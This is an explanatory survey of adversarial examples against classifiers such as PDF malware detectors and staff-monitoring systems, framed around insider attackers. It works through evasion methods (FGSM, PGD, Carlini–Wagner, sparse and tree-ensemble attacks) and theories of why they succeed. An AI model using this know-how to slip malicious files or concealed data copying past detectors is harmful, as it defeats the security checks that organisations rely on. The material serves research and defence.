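# Adversarial examples against classifiers when the attacker is an insider

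## What an adversarial example is and who counts as an insider

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or the name of the animal in a photograph. In the usual illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph "panda". An attacker then changes the pixels too slightly for the eye to notice, and the network outputs a different label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same example, thirteen years after researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks.

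Spam filters, malware detectors and systems that monitor staff are often classifiers, and some of the people whose messages, files or activity they classify would prefer a wrong label. Some of those people are insiders, meaning they have authorised access to the organisation that runs the classifier. An insider may know exactly how the model works or only that it exists.

The deliberate change to the input is called the perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case". Random changes of the same size do far less harm. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. For one small network, perturbations with an average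 size of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the network labelled about half of them correctly.

The true class of the input also has to stay the same. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) includes this condition in its formal definition, which requires that a person assign the original and altered versions to the same class. Similarly, a malicious file must still be able to do its damage after it is altered. If an attacker deletes the malicious code, the classifier will probably label the file "legitimate", but that label is now correct, so the file isn't an adversarial example.

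### One file through a classifier

A detector of malicious PDF files is a good running example because its inputs are simple to describe. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of this type in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013).

The raw input is a PDF file, which contains embedded objects such as scripts or pages. Keywords in the file specify each object's type, and the detector counts how often each keyword occurs. These counts are the features, the quantities the model receives as input. In the experiments, the researchers used about 100 keywords and capped every count at 100. The model therefore receives only a list of roughly 100 whole numbers, so two very different files with the same counts get the same label.

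The model turns the list into a single number, the score, which Biggio and colleagues write as g(x). In the simplest case the model is linear and the score is g(x) = w·x + b. The model multiplies each count by a weight fixed in training, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. A file with a score below the threshold, here zero, gets the label "legitimate", and any other file gets "malicious". Classifiers with more than two labels usually compute a score for each label and output the one with the highest score.

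Someone still has to decide what happens after the classifier assigns a label, such as whether a mail server blocks an attachment or a door stays locked. That response can also depend on the classifier's score. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

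Suppose that a detector uses only three keywords, with weights 0.5, 1 and −0.4 and a constant of −1, and that a file contains them 4, 1 and 0 times. Its score is 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the label is "malicious". The *margin* is the distance between the score and the value at which the label changes. That value is zero here, so the margin is 2. The *gradient* is the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. For a linear model it is the list of weights, so every extra occurrence of the third keyword lowers the score by 0.4. Five extra occurrences bring the score to zero, and a sixth changes the label. The *decision boundary* is the set of all inputs at which the label changes, which here means every combination of counts with a score of zero. In a neural network the boundary can bend and the gradient differs from one input to the next, but the same definitions apply.

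*Loss* is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. During training, developers lower the loss by adjusting the weights, keeping the training examples fixed. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input feature.

Calling a perturbation "small" also requires a way to measure its size. Szegedy and colleagues framed the task as an optimisation problem: given an image x and a wrong label l, find the shortest perturbation r such that f(x + r) = l, where f is the classifier and every pixel stays within its permitted range. They measured length with the L2 norm, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. Wei and colleagues also list the L0 norm, which counts how many features have changed, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to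 any one feature. None of these is right for every application. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues counted the keywords the attacker had added, since that is closer to the attacker's actual effort.

### Evasion, poisoning and the choice of label

Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained. In poisoning, the attacker interferes earlier, usually by changing the training data. An employee could attempt either one against the same system. *Adversarial machine learning in IoT from an insider point of view* (Aloraini, Javed and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on networks of connected devices (the "Internet of Things"), discusses an office whose doors open by face recognition. If the company asks staff for photographs to train the system, an employee can poison it by submitting a doctored one. An employee can also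 attempt evasion by holding a manipulated image up to the finished system's camera.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated targeted attacks by perturbing a set of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known image network, labelled them all "ostrich". Wei and colleagues consider targeted attacks much harder, because the attacker must raise the probability of one particular label above all the others. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, as in the PDF detector. It might matter to the employee at the door, who would need a targeted attack to be taken for the finance director rather than a stranger.

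### Origins

Researchers studied adversarial examples before the term existed. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters messages to get them through, and they designed a filter to do as well as possible against the adversary's best strategy. They assumed the adversary knew the classifier perfectly. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a classifier instead, with a penalty for each unit of change in a feature. This early work concerned linear classifiers. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues, working on malware detectors, and Szegedy and colleagues, working on deep image networks, independently showed how to construct the changes by following gradients. Szegedy's group coined the term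 "adversarial examples". Researchers first attributed these examples to nonlinearity and overfitting (fitting the training data too closely), but in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the main cause was that these networks are nearly linear.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Lowd and Meek disagreed with their predecessors over what to assume about the attacker. Researchers now state such assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

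Biggio and colleagues specify the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge for the PDF detector. The attacker wants the lowest score achievable, since a file that barely crosses the boundary would be caught again if the defender moved the threshold slightly. The attacker can change a file but not the training data. Removing an object often corrupts a PDF, while adding one is easy, so the attacker can only increase the keyword counts, and the total increase is capped. The attacker knows the features and the type of classifier in both versions of the attack, but knows the trained model itself in only one.

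In the current edition of the NIST taxonomy (March 2025), Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals for attacks on predictive models: making a system unavailable to others, making it produce wrong outputs (an "integrity violation"), and extracting private information. Evasion is an integrity violation. They also list six attacker capabilities, two of which matter most here. "Testing data control" is the ability to alter what the trained model receives, which every evasion attack needs. "Query access" is the ability to submit inputs and get the model's predictions back. The other four concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and the source code, and are mostly used for poisoning.

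The taxonomy divides attackers' knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings the developers chose for training. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, which analysts make mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works. Grey-box attackers fall in the wide range between the two. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, for example, or they may know the feature representation and hold data similar to the training set. Vassilev and colleagues single out knowledge of the features as important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where developers often compute features from raw records before giving them to a model.

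Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. That reasoning fits a cloud service that sells predictions to anyone, but it fits a staff-monitoring system less well, because the people being monitored may have no interface to it. An attacker can have knowledge of a model without query access to it, or the reverse.

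### Two definitions of the insider

NIST categorizes attackers by what they know and can do, not by who employs them. Two of the papers above try to link insider status to an attacker's level of knowledge, but they use different thresholds.

Wei and colleagues equate insider threat with white-box attack and with compromise from inside the organisation that provides the prediction service. Their insider may know the architecture and the network's intermediate results, and may be able to manipulate training. Their outsider is a black-box attacker who can reach only the prediction interface. This definition combines where a person works with what that person knows about the model. It also leaves out most people who work near a classifier. If a bank rents a fraud detector from a cloud provider, the bank's staff are outsiders, since the provider runs the service. The paper's main illustration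 of insider activity is poisoning, and the attacker in its step-by-step account of an attack with adversarial examples is an outsider.

The survey by Aloraini and colleagues defines an insider attacker as a person who is trying to harm an organisation without detection, on a platform that only authorised personnel can reach. It assumes that the attacker has white-box or grey-box knowledge, which is more realistic, but its case studies don't all fit this assumption. In one, a factory trains a model on data from sensors in its products, and the workers who label the data know all the features but nothing about the model. In the face-recognition case, the employee who hands in a doctored photograph knows nothing about either. That employee would not meet the survey's criteria for an insider attacker, but is probably the most ordinary insider in it. These cases are hypothetical, so they show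 what is conceivable but provide little evidence of what insiders have done.

For the attacks their survey collects from other researchers, Aloraini and colleagues selected papers with a white-box setting and read them as insider scenarios. In one, the researchers attacked Android malware detectors assuming perfect knowledge, and the survey's only comment is that this "can be an insider scenario". In another, the attacker has obtained the password to a smart home's network, which does not amount to authorised access. Much of this "insider" evidence is therefore just white-box evidence. It shows what someone with full knowledge could do, but not how many insiders have that knowledge.

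Many insiders would not have white-box knowledge of the model, because organisations divide up work and permissions. A payroll clerk and a machine-learning engineer may both have valid logins, while only the engineer can open the model. Even within the factory project, the people who train the model usually don't handle the raw data. If a firm buys its classifier from a vendor, perhaps nobody on the staff can inspect it. Conversely, if the firm uses a pre-trained model that anyone can download, an outsider may have close to white-box knowledge. It is therefore safer to define an insider by authorised access to the organisation alone, and to ask separately what each insider knows about the model.

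### Knowing a classifier and being scored by one

An insider can be someone with inside knowledge of a classifier, such as an engineer who trained it, an annotator who labelled its data or an analyst who set its threshold. The term can also mean a person whose behaviour the classifier scores. Aloraini and colleagues note that researchers have proposed machine learning for detecting insider attacks, including methods that analyse behaviour. Such a system might take an employee's logins and file downloads over a day as raw input, use counts of them as features, and prompt a call from the security team when the score is high.

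The engineer knows how the classifier works but may not control the inputs that matter. Someone who understands a bank's fraud detector, for example, still needs a transaction to send through it. The monitored employee controls all of their own logins and downloads, which amounts to NIST's testing data control, but may not know the features, the threshold or even that the score exists. An adversarial example must also keep its true class. An employee who is copying confidential files and rearranges the copying to lower the score meets this requirement, but one who notices the monitoring and stops copying does not, because the low score is now correct.

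Some people are in both positions. A security engineer who helps build the company's monitoring system is usually also an employee it monitors, so the engineer knows the model and controls one stream of its inputs.

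## How a small change of input flips the predicted label

An attacker who knows the weights w of a linear classifier with score g(x) = w·x + b can calculate the best perturbation by hand. Adding a perturbation δ to the input x changes the score by w·δ, regardless of x and b.

Suppose the attacker wants a lower score and may move every feature by at most ε (epsilon), which is a limit on the L∞ norm. The best choice is to move each feature the full distance against the sign of its weight, so down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Feature i then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and all the features together lower it by

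ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. No perturbation within the limit can lower the score by more than ε‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches the decision boundary when ε equals the margin divided by ‖w‖₁.

The best perturbation is different if the attacker wants the shortest one in the L2 norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖₂ can change the score by at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it does so only when it points along w or directly against it. The shortest distance from the input to the boundary is therefore

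g(x) / ‖w‖₂

or the margin divided by the L2 norm of the weights. This perturbation changes heavily weighted features more than lightly weighted ones, whereas the L∞ perturbation moves them all equally. Under the L0 norm, the attacker starts with the features whose weight multiplied by the permitted change is largest.

### A worked example with 100 features

Suppose a detector has 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and gives a malicious file a score g of 2.0. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts this score into a probability of 0.88 that the file is malicious. The L1 norm of the weights is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so moving every feature by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 10ε.

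| Perturbation | Score | Probability of "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| ε = 0.2, against the sign of each weight | 0 | 0.50 |
| ε = 0.3, against the sign of each weight | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| ε = 0.3, random signs | usually 1.7 to 2.3 | 0.85 to 0.91 |

With random signs, each feature raises or lowers the score by 0.03, and most of these changes cancel. The typical shift is 0.03 × √100 = 0.3, a tenth of the shift the chosen signs produce. To reach the boundary, at least 84 of the 100 random signs would have to match the chosen ones, which has a probability of roughly one in a trillion. The random and chosen perturbations are the same size under all three norms and differ only in direction.

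The L2 norm of the weights is 1, so the shortest L2 distance to the boundary is 2.0. The perturbation with ε = 0.2 has the same L2 length because all the weights here have the same magnitude. If the attacker could change individual features by a whole unit, changing 20 of them would be enough.

The gap between chosen and random directions widens as features are added. With 10,000 features and weights of ±0.01, the L2 norm of the weights is still 1 but the L1 norm is 100, so a chosen perturbation with ε = 0.02 moves a score of 2.0 to the boundary. Changing each feature by the same amount with random signs shifts the score by about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this to n features with an average weight magnitude of m. The chosen perturbation then shifts the score by εmn, which can grow with n even though no feature changes by more than ε.

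An attacker needs some knowledge of the model to find the direction, but it need not be perfect. In the 100-feature example, an attacker who gets 75 signs right and 25 wrong has half the full effect and needs ε = 0.4 to reach the boundary. With 60 right, the attacker needs ε = 1.0, and with 50 right, the change has no effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on a real linear model, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel's brightness by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction favored the wrong label, raised the error rate to 99%. A person looking at the perturbation would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

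### Following the gradient in a neural network

A neural network has no single list of weights linking inputs to scores, but its gradient at any given input plays the same role. An attacker with access to the network's internals can calculate the gradient with backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train it. Without that access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries or use another model's gradient instead.

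The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the linear recipe once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L(x, y) is the loss for input x with correct label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the features. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label instead and subtracts the step. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in both versions the attacker must also clip the result so that every pixel stays in its valid range.

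If the loss were linear around x, this single step would give the highest loss possible within the L∞ limit. For a real network the step only approximates that maximum, and it isn't designed to find the smallest perturbation that works. Still, when Goodfellow and colleagues used it on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, a maxout network, a type built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For the famous panda photograph they needed an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record.

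*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, α is the step size and Π (the projection) returns the input to the permitted region if a step has carried it outside. An attack with an L∞ limit runs as follows:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
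3. Move every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any feature that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. Then, if time allows, start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

In the 100-feature example, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the score falls from 2 to 1, then to 0, then to −1 in three steps, and projection cancels every later step. FGSM reaches the same point in one step, because a linear model's gradient has the same direction everywhere. Repeated steps help only where the gradient changes along the way.

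In neural networks, the gradient changes as the input changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several. They tested both attacks on a network trained to withstand them. The network classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing this network only with FGSM would therefore have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

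A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible perturbation. To check whether PGD was missing much stronger perturbations, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each image they tested. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were closely grouped, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

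### Searching for the smallest change

With FGSM and PGD, the attacker fixes the size of the perturbation and raises the loss as far as possible. The attacker can also fix the label and make the perturbation as small as possible, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed this approach into an attack that minimises

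‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term is the perturbation's size under the chosen norm. The function f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target label t, and the constant c balances the two aims. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f. The best produced perturbations about a third as large as the worst, which used cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier papers had most often suggested. For their L2 attack they settled on

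f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for label i before it converts scores into probabilities. The inner part is the lead of the best rival label over the target label. Once the target leads by κ (kappa), f stops falling and the attacker gains nothing by pushing further. Setting κ to zero gives an input that barely crosses the boundary, while a larger κ gives a more confident mistake at the cost of a larger perturbation.

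The 100-feature example shows why c matters. Let f be the detector's score, cut off at zero, and measure size by the squared L2 norm, as Carlini and Wagner do in this attack. If the attacker moves a distance d straight towards the boundary, the total to minimise is d² + c(2 − d). With c = 2, the minimum is at d = 1, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. With c = 4 or more, the minimum is at d = 2, on the boundary. We can't calculate c this way for a neural network, so Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for it, each with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent. To keep pixels in range, they wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over u.

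This attack is far slower than FGSM but much more thorough. It succeeded on every image tested, including on networks protected by a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In an extreme case, it changed a large image network's label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Because the search can stop at a local minimum, a smaller perturbation than the one it returns may exist.

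DeepFool, an untargeted attack that Carlini and Wagner also describe, uses the L2 distance formula more directly. The attacker treats the network as linear around the current input, calculates the shortest step to the nearest boundary, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes.

The L∞ norm is awkward for this kind of search because it registers only the largest change, so gradient descent gets no reason to reduce the others. The version that *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets out replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

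c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

### Changing only a few features

FGSM changes nearly every feature. This is acceptable for pixels but often impossible for files or records of behaviour, where many features are outside the attacker's control. Sparse attacks minimise the number of changed features, which is the L0 norm of the perturbation. Gradient descent can't minimise this number directly, because it changes only in whole steps and so has no useful gradient.

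The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), as Carlini and Wagner summarise it, selects pixels greedily. For each pair of pixels p and q, the attacker computes two sums from the gradients:

α = the combined effect of p and q on the target label's score

β = their combined effect on all the other labels' scores

The attacker considers only pairs of pixels that raise the target (α above zero) and lower its rivals (β below zero), and changes the pair with the largest −α·β. The attacker then recalculates and repeats until the label changes or the number of altered pixels reaches a preset maximum. The method may not find the smallest possible set of pixels, since the best pair at each step may not belong to the best set overall.

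Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack begins with an L2 attack in which every pixel may change. The attacker identifies the pixels that contributed least, restores them to their original values, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. This continues until the remaining pixels are too few to change the label. The procedure can't shrink the last successful set any further, but a different, smaller set may exist. According to Carlini and Wagner, the L0 attack was the first published attack to produce targeted errors on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels.

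### Decision trees have no useful gradient

Many classifiers of tabular data are *tree ensembles*, such as random forests and boosted trees. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that each internal node of a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The input ends at a leaf that holds a number, and the ensemble combines the numbers from all its trees. A boosted ensemble adds them and converts the sum into a probability.

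A tree-based model's score changes in jumps. If a tree tests whether a keyword occurs fewer than three times, files with three, four or forty occurrences all take the same branch. The gradient is zero between thresholds and undefined at them, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. The model is still vulnerable, because the attacker can search for the smallest change that crosses enough thresholds to flip the label.

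*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) describes two ways to find a small change of input that flips a tree ensemble's label. One is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables equal to 0 or 1 can represent the outcome of each comparison in the trees, while constraints keep the outcomes consistent (a count below three is also below five) and require the final label to change. If the solver finishes, it returns the nearest input with a different label, whereas PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack give only an upper limit on the distance to that input.

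Kantchelian and colleagues' faster method replaces the gradient with finite differences, which measure how much the ensemble's output changes when a feature moves by a finite step. The method no longer guarantees finding the smallest perturbation. In a digit-recognition test, they found both boosted trees and random forests "extremely susceptible" to evasion. This is a serious problem for any theory that adversarial examples are due to neural networks in particular.

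### Explanation 1: models are too linear

The attacks above find adversarial examples but don't explain why accurate classifiers have them so close to ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to neural networks being nearly linear. Developers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, but in such a network many small changes to the input add up, as in the worked example.

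"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether adversarial examples result from extreme nonlinearity by varying the perturbation size ε along the FGSM direction for one image of a digit and recording the network's ten scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore filled broad regions, not the small isolated pockets that extreme nonlinearity would be expected to produce.

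An adversarial example made for one model can also fool another, which is called *transfer*. The linear account attributes this to models learning similar weights when they are trained on the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples made on a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores inputs by their distance from a central point. When both the maxout network and the simpler model were wrong, the linear model chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Carlini and Wagner later found independent support for the linear account. The target label's score rose almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

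*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more strictly. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and FGSM directions crossed more region boundaries than random directions did. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the starting image, which would be impossible in a linear model.

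These results rule out exact linearity, but a path can cross many regions and still be nearly straight overall, as Carlini and Wagner's correlation suggests. The results are therefore compatible with the looser claim that networks are linear enough for small changes to accumulate, though this probably isn't a complete explanation. The worked example took the weights as given, and the linear account doesn't explain why training produces weights on patterns that people can't see. Nor is a tree ensemble linear at all.

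### Explanation 2: the data contain fragile but useful patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the weakness to the data. They use "feature" to mean a pattern in the data, not a measured input. A *non-robust feature* predicts the correct label well, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Training rewards accuracy, so a network learns non-robust features along with the patterns that people recognise, and an attacker can then manipulate the non-robust ones.

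The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trains a network on data that look entirely mislabelled. It perturbs a photograph of a dog until an existing network outputs "cat", then adds the photograph to a new training set with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog. After every image has been treated this way, a new network trained on the result classifies ordinary photographs well. It can't have learned this from the visible animals, so the perturbations must have contained something that also identifies real cats.

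*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this training set. In the first, the target labels are random, so the visible animal doesn't help predict the label. In the second, the visible animal predicts the label but is misleading on ordinary photographs, as it would be if every dog were labeled "cat". Networks learned the non-robust features even in the second version.

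Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from a training set. According to the summary in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), networks trained on what was left were less vulnerable to attack but also less accurate on ordinary images. This loss of accuracy would be expected if the fragile patterns helped networks classify images. The same paper points out that the theory explains why attacks transfer between networks, since separate networks learn the same fragile patterns if those patterns are really in the data.

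This is stronger evidence than the linear account has, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. It shows that some adversarial perturbations carry useful information, but not that all do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* says the theory doesn't address "adversarial bugs", which are perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights without adding or removing any real pattern.

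Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, which may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did better than chance for most of the images tested.

### Explanation 3: high-dimensional space leaves little room

Other explanations rely on geometry alone. In a space with many dimensions, almost every input can be close to a misclassified one, even when misclassified inputs are rare.

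Suppose that inputs have n features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of an error, and this is true of any classifier with that error rate. The distance doesn't depend on n, but the typical length of an input is √n. With 10,000 features the typical length is 100, so for half the inputs a change of little more than 2% of that length is enough to reach an error.

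The calculation's weak point is its assumption that inputs are distributed like random noise. Photographs and files are not, and the distance to the nearest error depends on how the real inputs are distributed. The calculation also shows only that errors exist nearby, not why two separately trained models would make the same one.

Dimension can't be the whole explanation, because models that take the same 784 MNIST pixels as input behave very differently. Goodfellow and colleagues gave several models 10,000 noise images and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above one half. A maxout network did so for 98.35% of the images and an RBF network for none. Under FGSM, the RBF network was wrong on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Mądry and colleagues found a similarly wide range among more conventional networks. With each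 pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3, a network with ordinary training had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM, while a network trained on attacked images kept 89.3% under their strongest attack.

### Explanation 4: networks store many features in shared directions

The most recent explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer of a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a concept the network represents internally, such as "has fur". A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap.

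Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1), then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

The interference is the sum of the other features' contributions to a reading. With three features spaced evenly around a circle, for example, each product vⱼ·vᵢ between two different features is −0.5, so activating one feature at strength 1 lowers the reading of the other two by 0.5. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their contributions to one reading all have the same sign and add up inside the network, by the same arithmetic as in the worked example.

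Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks to resist attack also reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability appear to influence each other.

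Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, a full-size image network, so they relied on indirect signs. They trained sparse autoencoders, models that try to separate a layer's overlapping features. The autoencoders reconstructed robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less overlap. In the last layer, images altered with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, as the theory predicts, but images altered with FGSM activated only 1.02 times as many. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD's greater strength, but the predicted pattern is still nearly absent in that layer for FGSM, which is also a standard attack.

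Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled overlap directly by forcing information through a narrow layer. In their simplest task, each group of inputs supplies evidence for one class, and the class with the largest total is the correct label, so the correct label is known exactly for any altered input. They derived the best L2 perturbation from the overlaps between classes. PGD perturbations matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction.

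That match is less impressive than it looks, because the network in this task is linear. The derived perturbation follows the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients by design. In a more informative experiment, the researchers widened the layer until every class had its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial examples. But this result may also have a simple explanation, which is that without compression the network can learn the exact rule and so makes no errors to exploit.

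Their results on transfer are harder to explain in other ways. They trained pairs of networks on the same task from different random starting points and varied the correlations between inputs. With uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. On this account, two models can share a weakness because similar data led them to compress similarly.

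In vision transformers, a common type of image network, Stevinson and colleagues then measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate on clean images, at 58.7% against 89.3%. Strong regularisation, which discourages large weights during training, gave a correlation of 0.79 without any narrow layer, so the effect doesn't depend on an artificial design. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

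Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of one explanation, since superposition is a way of storing features and non-robust features are some of what gets stored. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect them using small networks like those of Gorton and Lewis. He created data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Networks trained to resist attack stopped representing exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity he tested, while networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

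The result fits the idea that robust training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, but the experiment's design made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, so a perturbation of fixed size would overwhelm the weak ones first. Elimadi also tested only the range of rarity where robust training consistently removed more features, and his networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. He names real-world models as the next step.

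## From changed features to real inputs

Each attack in the previous section produces a list of numbers that fools the model, but the attacker still needs a real input that produces those numbers. This is easy with a photograph, because the features are the pixels and an image file can store almost any combination of them. With a PDF file, a network connection or an employee's working day, the model receives only measurements, and the measurements the attacker wants may not match anything that could exist.

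*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the *problem space* and the set of vectors that the model reads the *feature space*. A function φ (phi) maps each object z to its feature vector φ(z). Finding an object that has a given vector is the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. It is hard because φ usually has no inverse. Many objects can share one vector, as two PDF files with the same keyword counts do, and some vectors belong to no object.

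The attacker can follow the gradient back through φ to the object itself if φ is differentiable, for instance when a neural network computes its own internal features from pixels. This rarely works for software, because a program either contains a particular function call or doesn't, with no small step between the two.

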